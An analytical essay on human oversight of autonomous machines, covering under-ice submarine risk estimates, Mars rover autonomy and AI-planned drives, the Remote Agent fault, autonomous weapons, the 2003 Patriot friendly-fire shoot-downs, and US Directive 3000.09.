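In January 2009 a research ship took the submarine Autosub3 to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. It completed three 60-kilometre missions under the ice. On the next, mission 431, its collision avoidance failed 55 kilometres in and it hit the ice. It abandoned the mission and navigated back to the rendezvous point in open water with a damaged nose.

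The submarine had also discovered a ridge about 300 metres high under the glacier. The scientists wanted two more missions to study it, each covering about 100 kilometres under the ice. The damage was easy to repair, but the team had to decide whether it was still worth risking the submarine.

Three of the centre's own experts judged that a failure like the one on mission 431 would cause a loss 58 per cent of the time. The team added this judgment to the records and fitted a smooth curve, known as a Weibull curve, to the results:

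*S*(*r*) = exp[−(*r*/3055)<sup>0.5716</sup>]

The exponent is less than 1, so the risk per kilometre falls as the submarine travels farther. The team divided *S*(*X*) by *S*(*Y*) to find the chance of surviving to distance *X* after monitoring as far as *Y*. Brito and Griffiths report a risk of about 5 per cent per mission and 9 per cent for the two missions together, with 100 kilometres under the ice and 48 kilometres of monitoring.

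Those figures are correct only if the monitored 48 kilometres are part of the 100. In that case, the submarine travels just 52 kilometres by itself. If it has to cover 100 kilometres under the ice after the monitoring ends, the calculation is *S*(148)/*S*(48), and the risk is higher:

| Arrangement | Distance travelled unmonitored | Risk on one mission | Risk over two missions |
|---|---|---|---|
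| No monitoring | 100 km | 13% | 25% |
| 48 km monitored, as part of the 100 km | 52 km | 5% | 9% |
| 48 km monitored, then 100 km under the ice | 100 km | 8% | 15% |

The last row seems closer to what happened. The first of the two missions covered 157 kilometres, about 110 of them under the ice. Even 15 per cent would have been below the 20 per cent that the director had accepted for the fuller programme, although that limit covered all nine of its missions.

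The director approved the missions. After a 27-kilometre test without faults, Autosub3 completed both and came back. Its return doesn't show which risk estimate was better, because the submarine would probably have survived if either had been correct.

The experts who assessed the collision worked for the institution that wanted to continue. This is a weakness, though an outside panel would have been hard to assemble mid-voyage. In *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations*, Loh, Brito and colleagues also criticise existing methods for focusing on technical faults and neglecting organisational factors. A survival curve based on old faults can't account for the later departure of the engineers who prepared those missions.

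### The loss of Ran

Ran, a seven-metre submarine that belonged to the University of Gothenburg, had a good record under ice. In 2022 it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres back and forth under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica over 27 days, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a US-British research programme. Its operators programmed the route in advance. They began near the seabed and outside the cavity beneath the shelf, and sent Ran close to the underside of the ice only after they had learned more about the area.

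In early 2024 Ran returned to the same ice shelf for the last planned dive of an expedition and did not appear at the rendezvous point. The university dates the loss to January, while the collaboration dates it to the first weekend of February. The ship broke off its journey home, and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but did not find Ran. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* quotes expedition leader Anna Wåhlin, who suspected that Ran had run into trouble and that something had then stopped it from getting out. The university's accounts mention no formal inquiry and give no cause.

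Investigators therefore learned even less about Ran than about Autosub2. If a submarine can't send data from under the ice and then sinks or gets stuck, its owners lose its log and can't use it to correct the next plan. The replacement, Ran II, will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. Both improvements are sensible, but nobody knows whether either would have saved Ran.

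### Signal delay and safe mode

Spacecraft operators can usually get their data back, but only after a delay. Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, so a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to reach it. The delay varies from about 3 to 22 minutes as the planets move. When Perseverance landed there in February 2021, the descent took about 7 minutes and the signal took more than 11 to reach Earth, so the rover was already on the ground when engineers learned that the descent had begun.

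Most spacecraft have a fallback called safe mode for less hurried situations. If the fault-protection software detects a problem it can't handle, it stops the planned activities and switches off equipment the spacecraft doesn't need. It then keeps the spacecraft powered and at a safe temperature, points an antenna towards Earth, and waits. Engineers can then spend days working out what happened.

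NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had overloaded while compressing old data and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer and contacted Earth after about 80 minutes of silence. A message and its reply took nine hours, but engineers returned the probe to its planned observations by 7 July.

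During the flyby, waiting for instructions from Earth would have meant missing Pluto, so the engineers had prepared a different fallback for those days. The spacecraft would try to fix a problem and rejoin its schedule without stopping to contact Earth. Designers have to choose between these two fallbacks before each phase of a mission, depending on whether the spacecraft or the opportunity is harder to replace.

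### What Perseverance chooses for itself

Perseverance's operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) plan its activities day by day. For a drive, they mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and zones the rover must avoid. They also set limits, such as how steeply it may tilt. The rover then photographs the ground ahead, maps the hazards and finds its own path between the waypoints. If it exceeds a limit or can't find a safe path, it stops and waits for a new plan.

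Someone watching from Earth could not stop a Mars rover in time to avoid a nearby rock. On its longest drive in one Martian day, in June 2025, Perseverance covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). At that average speed, the rover would travel about 62 metres if a picture took 20 minutes to reach Earth and an order to stop took another 20 to return. The rover's own cameras can detect a rock before it gets there.

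By 11 October 2026 Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world. Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance* puts the autonomous share at more than 90 per cent. However, Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, who repeat this figure, also give a breakdown that doesn't seem to match it:

| Driving mode, up to December 2025 | What the rover does | Share of distance |
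|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Finds a way around hazards and keep-out zones | 75% |
| Guarded | Checks the planned path and stops if it meets an obstacle | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 23% |

The larger figure probably includes unguarded drives on which the rover also mapped the terrain but did not use the map to change its path. The 75 per cent figure is therefore the better measure of who selects the route. It is still far higher than the figure for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which drove themselves for about 5 per cent of their distance, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*.

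The operators revise the rover's limits between drives, a clear case of what Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its visual odometry kept failing. This system compares successive pictures to measure how far the rover has moved and detect when its wheels are slipping. The failures ended two drives early. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual response to these failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm, and they knew from the rover's design that it could free itself even after 20 metres of wheel movement without progress. The rover reached more distinctive terrain after 26 metres, and visual odometry began working again.

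Other limits were too cautious for the terrain. At first the rover could not drive itself on slopes steeper than 16 degrees. This limit, together with denser rocks, ruled out autonomous driving for about two months in 2024. The team ran simulations before raising such limits, and developed new software to help with difficult ground. The software reached Mars in August 2025, but the team left some new features off because it had not finished testing them on the duplicate rover on Earth. Engineers had removed some of that rover's motors for another test.

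This kind of oversight takes a lot of skilled work. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team in little more than a year and that, because of budget cuts, the team could replace only 40 per cent of the staff it lost. It was still completing the software tests when the paper was written. Even a rover that needs nobody to watch it may become less safe if too few people are available to prepare its next drive.

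### The Remote Agent experiment

For a few days in May 1999, software called Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1, an experimental NASA probe tens of millions of kilometres from Earth. Engineers normally send a probe a list of commands to carry out at set times, but they sent Remote Agent goals instead. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a diagnosis program compared the sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to find faults.

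Remote Agent worked out its own sequence of tasks, unlike a vehicle with orders written in the Naval Postgraduate School's mission language. The engineers could test many sequences, but they couldn't approve each one in advance. They reduced the risk by keeping the ordinary fault protection underneath Remote Agent and making sure they could stop the experiment with a command from the ground.

The experiment began on 17 May. Remote Agent made its plan, started the ion engine and responded correctly to a simulated fault in which a camera would not switch off. The next day, the ground team noticed from the probe's data that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off on schedule. The spacecraft was healthy, but part of the software had stopped responding.

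The cause was a timing fault. One part of the program checked whether a certain event had happened and, if it hadn't, went to sleep until it did. If another part signalled the event in the brief interval between the check and the sleep, the first part would miss the signal and wait forever. Programmers can prevent this by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt, but they had omitted this protection in one place.

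Ordinary testing is bad at finding such faults because they depend on a coincidence. If the coincidence occurs in one run in 1,000, the chance that it never appears in 300 tests is 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or 74 per cent. A model checker can find the fault more reliably because it examines every order in which the steps could occur. In 1997 researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had used one on another part of the executive and found five timing errors, including one of the same kind as the fault in flight. Nobody had used a model checker on the part that failed.

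The ground team collected the data it needed, stopped Remote Agent by command and returned the probe to its ordinary software. The engineers found the cause within hours. They could have sent a correction, but they judged that the fault was unlikely to recur in a short run and that hastily tested software might be riskier. They instead prepared a shorter experiment and ran it on 21 May. Remote Agent handled three more simulated faults, and the experiment met the rest of its objectives.

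The recovery depended on the hazard developing slowly. Even at full thrust, the ion engine changed the probe's speed by less than a metre per second in an hour, so the team had time to notice the fault, decide what to do and send a command. The same fault during a landing would probably have destroyed the spacecraft.

### Mars routes planned by AI

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes that an AI model had planned on Earth. JPL used Anthropic's model Claude to place the waypoints, a job human planners normally do. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and assembled a route from ten-metre segments. It also critiqued and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

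Before sending the AI-planned drive commands to Mars, JPL ran them through a virtual copy of the Perseverance rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

JPL says the AI planned the routes without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers reviewed the routes and made minor changes. The rover's drivers adjusted the route at one narrow corridor because ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, but there is reason to believe this detail because it makes the company's model look slightly less capable.

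The simulation could not have revealed ripples that were missing from its map, but the drivers had a second source of information.

Using AI this way changes who writes the pre-launch specification, but people still approve it and the rover still avoids obstacles by itself. JPL's engineers expect it to halve route-planning time. Two successful drives are very little evidence of how often the model makes dangerous mistakes. If the model does well for a year, reviewers may start to check its routes less carefully, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road. JPL could measure this by occasionally inserting a route with a known error and recording whether reviewers find it.

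### Why these missions can do without a monitor

Live monitoring is impossible under ice, so the main decision is whether to allow the mission at all. Owners can reasonably accept a risk of losing the vehicle that would be unacceptable for a bus, mainly because a failure under an ice shelf or on Mars endangers almost nobody else. These missions can still cause harm, since a lost submarine leaves its batteries in the sea and a spacecraft could carry microbes to another planet, but engineers can address much of this before launch, for example by cleaning the spacecraft.

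The owner also bears most of the loss. Ran cost 38 million Swedish kronor, paid by a foundation. Wåhlin said of its disappearance that "we knew something like this could happen". Insurance covered only part of the cost of a replacement. The university needed a large donation for the rest and expected delivery in the winter of 2026/2027. An owner who stands to lose this much has good reason to estimate the risk honestly. Scientists elsewhere also lose data when a submarine disappears, but most of them would rather have a risky mission than none.

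Many of the hazards on Mars are also slow. Rocks don't move, and a rover that stops in front of one can usually wait for days. When Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009, its operators had months to try to free it, although they never succeeded. Submarines have less time, because they can hit the ice within a minute of detecting it and have limited power, so the case for letting them run unwatched depends much more on who would be harmed.

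The same research team therefore could not use its under-ice approval for a survey in a busy harbour, even with the same submarine and estimated failure rate. Its director can accept a 20 per cent chance of losing the centre's own property, but has no right to accept the risk of a collision on behalf of people in another boat.

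## Weapons that select targets after launch

Armed forces use several kinds of weapon that pick their targets after launch, when it may be too late to intervene, even though launching a weapon also puts people at risk whom they do not mean to harm.

CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an attack as a sequence of steps, including finding a possible target, tracking it, identifying it, timing the shot and guiding the weapon. With an ordinary guided missile, a person chooses the target and the missile only has to reach it. Before launching the weapons described here, people specify a kind of target, an area and often a period of time. The weapon then attacks whatever fits, without a person deciding on each target.

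### Mines, guns, munitions and drones

| Weapon | What people fix before launch | What the machine selects | Whether a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine with a target signature | The kind of ship, the place, and when the mine switches on and off | Which passing ship to attack | Usually not, once a navy has laid it |
| Phalanx gun | The criteria for a threat, the directions of fire, and when automatic mode starts | Which approaching object to shoot, and when | Yes, but within seconds |
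| Harpy munition | The search area, the kinds of radar and the flight time | Which radar to attack | No |
| V2U drone, as Ukrainian sources describe it | Pictures of the terrain for navigation and, apparently, the kinds of object to look for | Which object to attack | Possibly on early examples, but not on later ones without a radio link |

The simplest sea mines explode when any ship touches them. Others detect a ship's signature, meaning its effect on the magnetic field, sound or water pressure around it. A navy can set such a mine to ignore small vessels, but a signature reveals little about who owns a ship or what it carries. A tanker may set off the mine as readily as a naval supply ship. Civilian ships are safe mainly if they know where the minefield is and stay away. Many modern mines disable themselves after a set time. Older ones often don't, and navies still find mines from both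 world wars in the Baltic.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a warship from missiles that have got past its other defences. In automatic mode, it finds approaching objects, compares their speed and course with its criteria, and fires. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers a mile in just over five seconds, so a sailor would have only that long to recognise a mistake and order the gun to stop. The crew has more influence when it decides whether to switch on automatic mode.

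Phalanx has also hit friendly forces by accident. In February 1991 the gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse a missile, and several rounds struck the Missouri. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft instead of the target it was towing. Nobody died in either accident.

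Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It dives onto enemy radars and destroys itself if it finds none. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the US military's definition. Few civilian objects emit a signal like a military radar's, so Harpy's targets are fairly distinct. But Harpy detects only the signal, so it would not detect a hospital beside the radar. Harop, a later Israeli munition, has a camera and a link that lets a person call off the attack.

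*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, counts Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy-type munitions among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. It treats their brittleness and opacity as design problems rather than operator failures, because the conditions for effective oversight are largely settled by the time a weapon enters service. That seems right for Harpy, whose operators can do nothing after launch, but less so for Phalanx, because a captain can still keep the gun out of automatic mode when friendly aircraft are near.

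### Drones that search after losing their link

Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam each other's radio signals, so drones often lose contact with their operators before they reach a target. Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock for this situation. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider, the operator marks a target for the drone's camera, and the drone keeps steering towards it if the signal drops. The operator can then no longer call off the attack, but has already seen and chosen the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian regiment, says in the same article that the systems in use still largely keep a person in the loop.

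The Russian V2U reportedly chooses its own target. Ukraine's military intelligence service published its findings on the drone in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeats the claims that the drone can use AI to navigate and strike, but with the condition "if these reports are true".

Whether anyone can stop a V2U strike drone seems to depend on when it was built. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators could take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile network. In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist, wrote that he had now come across a third captured V2U without a modem, and that the drone no longer had any communication link. Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026) quotes him and also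 repeats his statement that such drones had attacked crowds at a market.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat and continues to develop it despite civilian casualties. The report relies on Ukrainian examinations of captured V2U drones, which found enough computing power to run recognition software but no remote-control equipment, and on reports of how the drones behaved in flight.

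The lack of a link is good evidence that nobody could have stopped these drones. It is weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a link could also fly to a fixed point selected before launch. Navigating by comparing camera images with stored ones doesn't show that a drone chose its target either, since Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. If a drone without a link repeatedly hit moving vehicles, that would be much harder to explain without some kind of target recognition. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* finds that drones of this kind generally still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, though the V2U could be an exception.

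Similar claims have followed about other Russian weapons. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry described a version of the Molniya drone that flies between pre-set points without a radio link and then looks for a target, according to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. Such software can show what a drone was able to look for, but it is not enough to prove how the drone came to hit those three people. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study from November 2026, extends the claim to cruise missiles, again citing Ukrainian intelligence.

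Nearly all this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has a motive to publicise Russian weapons that kill civilians without a human decision, but also has the wreckage. It is reasonable to believe that Russia is using drones that nobody can recall after launch, but how those drones selected their victims in particular strikes remains unproven.

The evidence for an older claim, about Libya, is weaker still. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that pro-government forces had pursued retreating fighters and supply convoys with drones and with weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strikes, according to Just Security. The panel did not document any attack in which a Kargu-2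 chose its target without an operator, or establish that such an attack had killed anyone. News stories claiming that an autonomous drone had killed people for the first time therefore went beyond the evidence.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Operators cannot monitor a drone in real time without a communications link to it. Even when people are present, live monitoring does not always prevent mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries had crews at the controls, but the batteries still shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

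Early on 23 March, Kuwait time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

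The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement, so the inquiry examined the rules and the information they had. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

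The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

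Training made Patriot crews less likely to question the display. They learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats more than on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if it had been a real missile, it would have been heading for them, and waiting would have been dangerous. A junior defence minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

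Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that this battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot. He counts the automatic classification, the IFF and the person as three safeguards that failed. They were not independent, because the missing IFF reply was one of the characteristics that Patriot used to classify a missile, and the crew based their decision on both the classification and the missing reply. The crew were a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, but they had little information that the machine did not have.

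After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries under the battalion's command were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for the missile and found the aircraft instead, while Scharre treats the reason it hit that aircraft as unknown.

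The officer's order had become the step that determined whether the missile fired, but the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In both cases, the shot went ahead even though people with the authority to prevent it were present.

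According to the US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited the war badly because they were designed for heavy missile attacks. In 30 days of fighting, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, probably successfully, and shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake for every 20,000 sorties, but two of Patriot's 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2 per cent of its engagements would have been against friendly aircraft, and the advice to trust the system might have been sensible.

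The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley agrees that crews need to be able to question the system, but he doubts that putting them at the controls is enough. He calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". The Army added false classifications like those of 2003 to its training, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when crews met situations they had not practised.

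Scharre points out that the people involved limited the damage by realising something was wrong and stopping Patriot from firing on more aircraft. A version that nobody could stop might have repeated the Tornado mistake many times, because every battery would have had the same flaw. People make mistakes too, but thousands of them are unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. Human intervention did not prevent the loss of a second aircraft, however, which happened under the arrangement that commanders had introduced after the first. The Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, only after this second loss. Hawley says that practically took Patriot out of the war, but Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire.

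Such incidents have continued. *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (New Lines Magazine, 2026) reports that a US Navy ship shot down an American jet in December 2024 after mistaking it for a missile. It also covers the loss of three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, in which nobody died. Many observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, and neither government had yet explained what happened. The case is not evidence about automated air defence until they do.

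### Why defence against missiles is less controversial

Even people who criticise automated weapons often accept them against missiles. Hawley supports extensive automation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators could not keep up. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues against letting machines make lethal decisions in ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that campaign groups were particularly concerned about civilian casualties, while military leaders also feared friendly fire.

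A missile is easy to describe because few other objects fly at a ship at 300 metres per second, and destroying one kills nobody on board. Aircraft are harder to tell apart. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Patriot cases alongside three airliners that such systems shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020, killing 764 people. These deaths show that "air defence" is too broad a category to approve as a whole, though they don't show that machines would do worse, since human crews fired the missiles.

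People and vehicles on the ground are harder still. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He thinks a soldier can use context to judge which, whereas a computer only compares patterns. His own experience supports him less clearly than he suggests. As a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he had radio intercepts, snipers with telescopic sights and experienced soldiers, but he still authorised fire on the wrong position, which wounded two of his own men. A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that a machine only needs to make fewer such mistakes than soldiers do. But even a machine that rarely makes mistakes can harm many civilians if it encounters enough of them.

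Suppose that a drone recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. These figures are invented, and they may flatter any real drone. The share of its matches that are civilian depends on who is there:

| Place | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Share of matches that are civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert camp | 10 | 20 | 0.2% |
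| Quiet road near the front | 10 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Busy road | 10 | 5,000 | 36% |
| Busy road after the military vehicles have left | 0 | 5,000 | 100% |

The software is the same in every row, so a test in the desert would provide little evidence of how the weapon would perform on the busy road. Patriot had the same problem among 41,000 friendly sorties.

The risk of attacking a civilian vehicle by mistake also grows with the length of the search. A ship's crew can switch Phalanx to automatic for a few minutes during an attack and then switch it off. If the drone instead watches a road that carries 500 civilian vehicles an hour and no military ones, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 39 per cent after one hour and 86 per cent after four. A time limit is therefore one of the most useful rules people can set before launch.

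Sea mines don't fit this pattern well. They can wait for months, they distinguish poorly between ships, and nobody can recall them, yet navies may lawfully lay them. The best defence of this is that a mine usually stays where the navy put it, so ships that have been warned can go around it, whereas people can't avoid a drone that is searching the road they live on.

There is also less need for a searching weapon to act without human approval than for a ship's defenses to do so. If a ship's crew takes too long to approve a shot, the incoming missile may kill them. If nobody is available to approve a drone's target, the drone can usually abandon the attack, and the army loses a drone and an opportunity. That may be a serious loss in a war, especially when jamming stops most drones, but abandoning the attack is a fallback that the ship does not have.

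Finally, the situation can change between launch and strike. Phalanx fires within seconds of detecting a missile, so very little changes in that time. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that its aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 40 kilometres per hour, each could be anywhere within 13 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 560 square kilometres. The commander approved an attack on one group in one place, and it is unclear whether that approval covers searching the whole area for single tanks. The commander also could not have known which villages the tanks would be near, or whether their crews would be trying to surrender.

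## Law and military policy on human judgment over the use of force

A commander who sends drones to attack a formation of tanks must comply with the international law of armed conflict and her own government's policy. Both impose detailed requirements on her before the attack but few on anyone during it.

### What the law requires before and during an attack

The fullest statement of the legal duties of people who plan or decide on an attack is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and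 avoid excessive civilian harm.

Once an attack has begun, Article 57 also requires that it be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. The article specifies who must verify the target beforehand, but not who must watch for changes or how closely. A soldier steering a missile through its camera can see a bus drive into view and turn the missile away. If nobody can see the target, the duty has little practical effect because nobody would notice such a change.

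Choosing the weapon is one of a commander's duties before an attack, so she has to justify picking one that nobody can call off. If only some of her drones have a working video link, she needs a good reason to send the others. If the enemy is jamming every link, she may have no such choice, and civilians' safety then depends on the limits she sets before launch.

### Three categories of weapon

American policy on these weapons is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. It defines three categories:

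| Category | Who selects the target | What a person can do after activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who selects individual targets or a specific group | Depends on the weapon, and may be nothing | A missile fired at a chosen ship |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | Phalanx in automatic mode |
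| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Harpy |

Semi-autonomous weapons differ from the others in that a human operator selects the target, whether or not anyone monitors the weapon. A "fire and forget" missile therefore counts as semi-autonomous even though its operator may have no further influence after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates this category with "human in the loop", which accurately describes the choice of target but not the missile's flight.

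The definition of a specific target group therefore matters. It includes a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. Otherwise, a commander could tell a drone to hunt for any tank of a certain model and still call the drone semi-autonomous, on the grounds that she had selected the targets.

The operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Engineers could test whether she has enough time by adding up the seconds she needs to detect a mistake, decide and act. A sailor with five seconds to recognise that Phalanx is aiming at the wrong object may not be able to stop it in time, even with a working stop button. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it doesn't set a minimum time that operators must have to use them.

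The directive, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, does not cover several types of weapons, including unguided munitions, cyber weapons and mines. It excludes sea mines even though they may remain active longer than any drone before striking a target.

### Appropriate judgment and the duty to stop or ask

Every weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls the term flexible because the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. People can exercise this judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who chooses Harpy's search area and launch time may therefore have exercised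 enough judgment.

This flexibility is sensible for a policy that covers both a ship's last defence against missiles and a drone searching a road. But it means outsiders can rarely show that a commander has exercised too little judgment.

The rule on time and place is easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must either end the engagement (a fallback) or get further input from an operator before continuing (an escalation). A drone without a link can use only the fallback. However, the commander sets the limits, and the directive gives no maximum, so the rule doesn't prevent a commander from having a drone search a populated valley all day.

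The directive does not require a live monitor for autonomous weapons in general. By definition, these weapons can select and engage targets without further intervention, and the directive sets out how officials may approve them. Operators must have feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures to deactivate its functions, but these requirements do not oblige anyone to watch the weapon during a mission. Before US forces receive the weapon, officials must also confirm that there is a "monitoring regime" for changes in its environment, data and use. This regime is what Baum and Laux call asynchronous correction, because it can improve later missions but cannot save anyone in the current one.

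The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. This requirement is difficult to reconcile with a munition that nobody can contact. A self-destruct timer might satisfy it, but a timer cannot detect unintended behaviour, and the directive doesn't settle whether one would be enough.

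### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most other autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need a second approval before fielding, for which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a legal review and, before fielding, tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.

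An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule suits a drone that has proved reliable only in the desert and may next have to search a busy road. However, the directive sets no numerical limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target, and requires only "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements. If officials decided to accept a rate of one in 1,000, they would need, under the rule of three, about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake.

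Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again engaging only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

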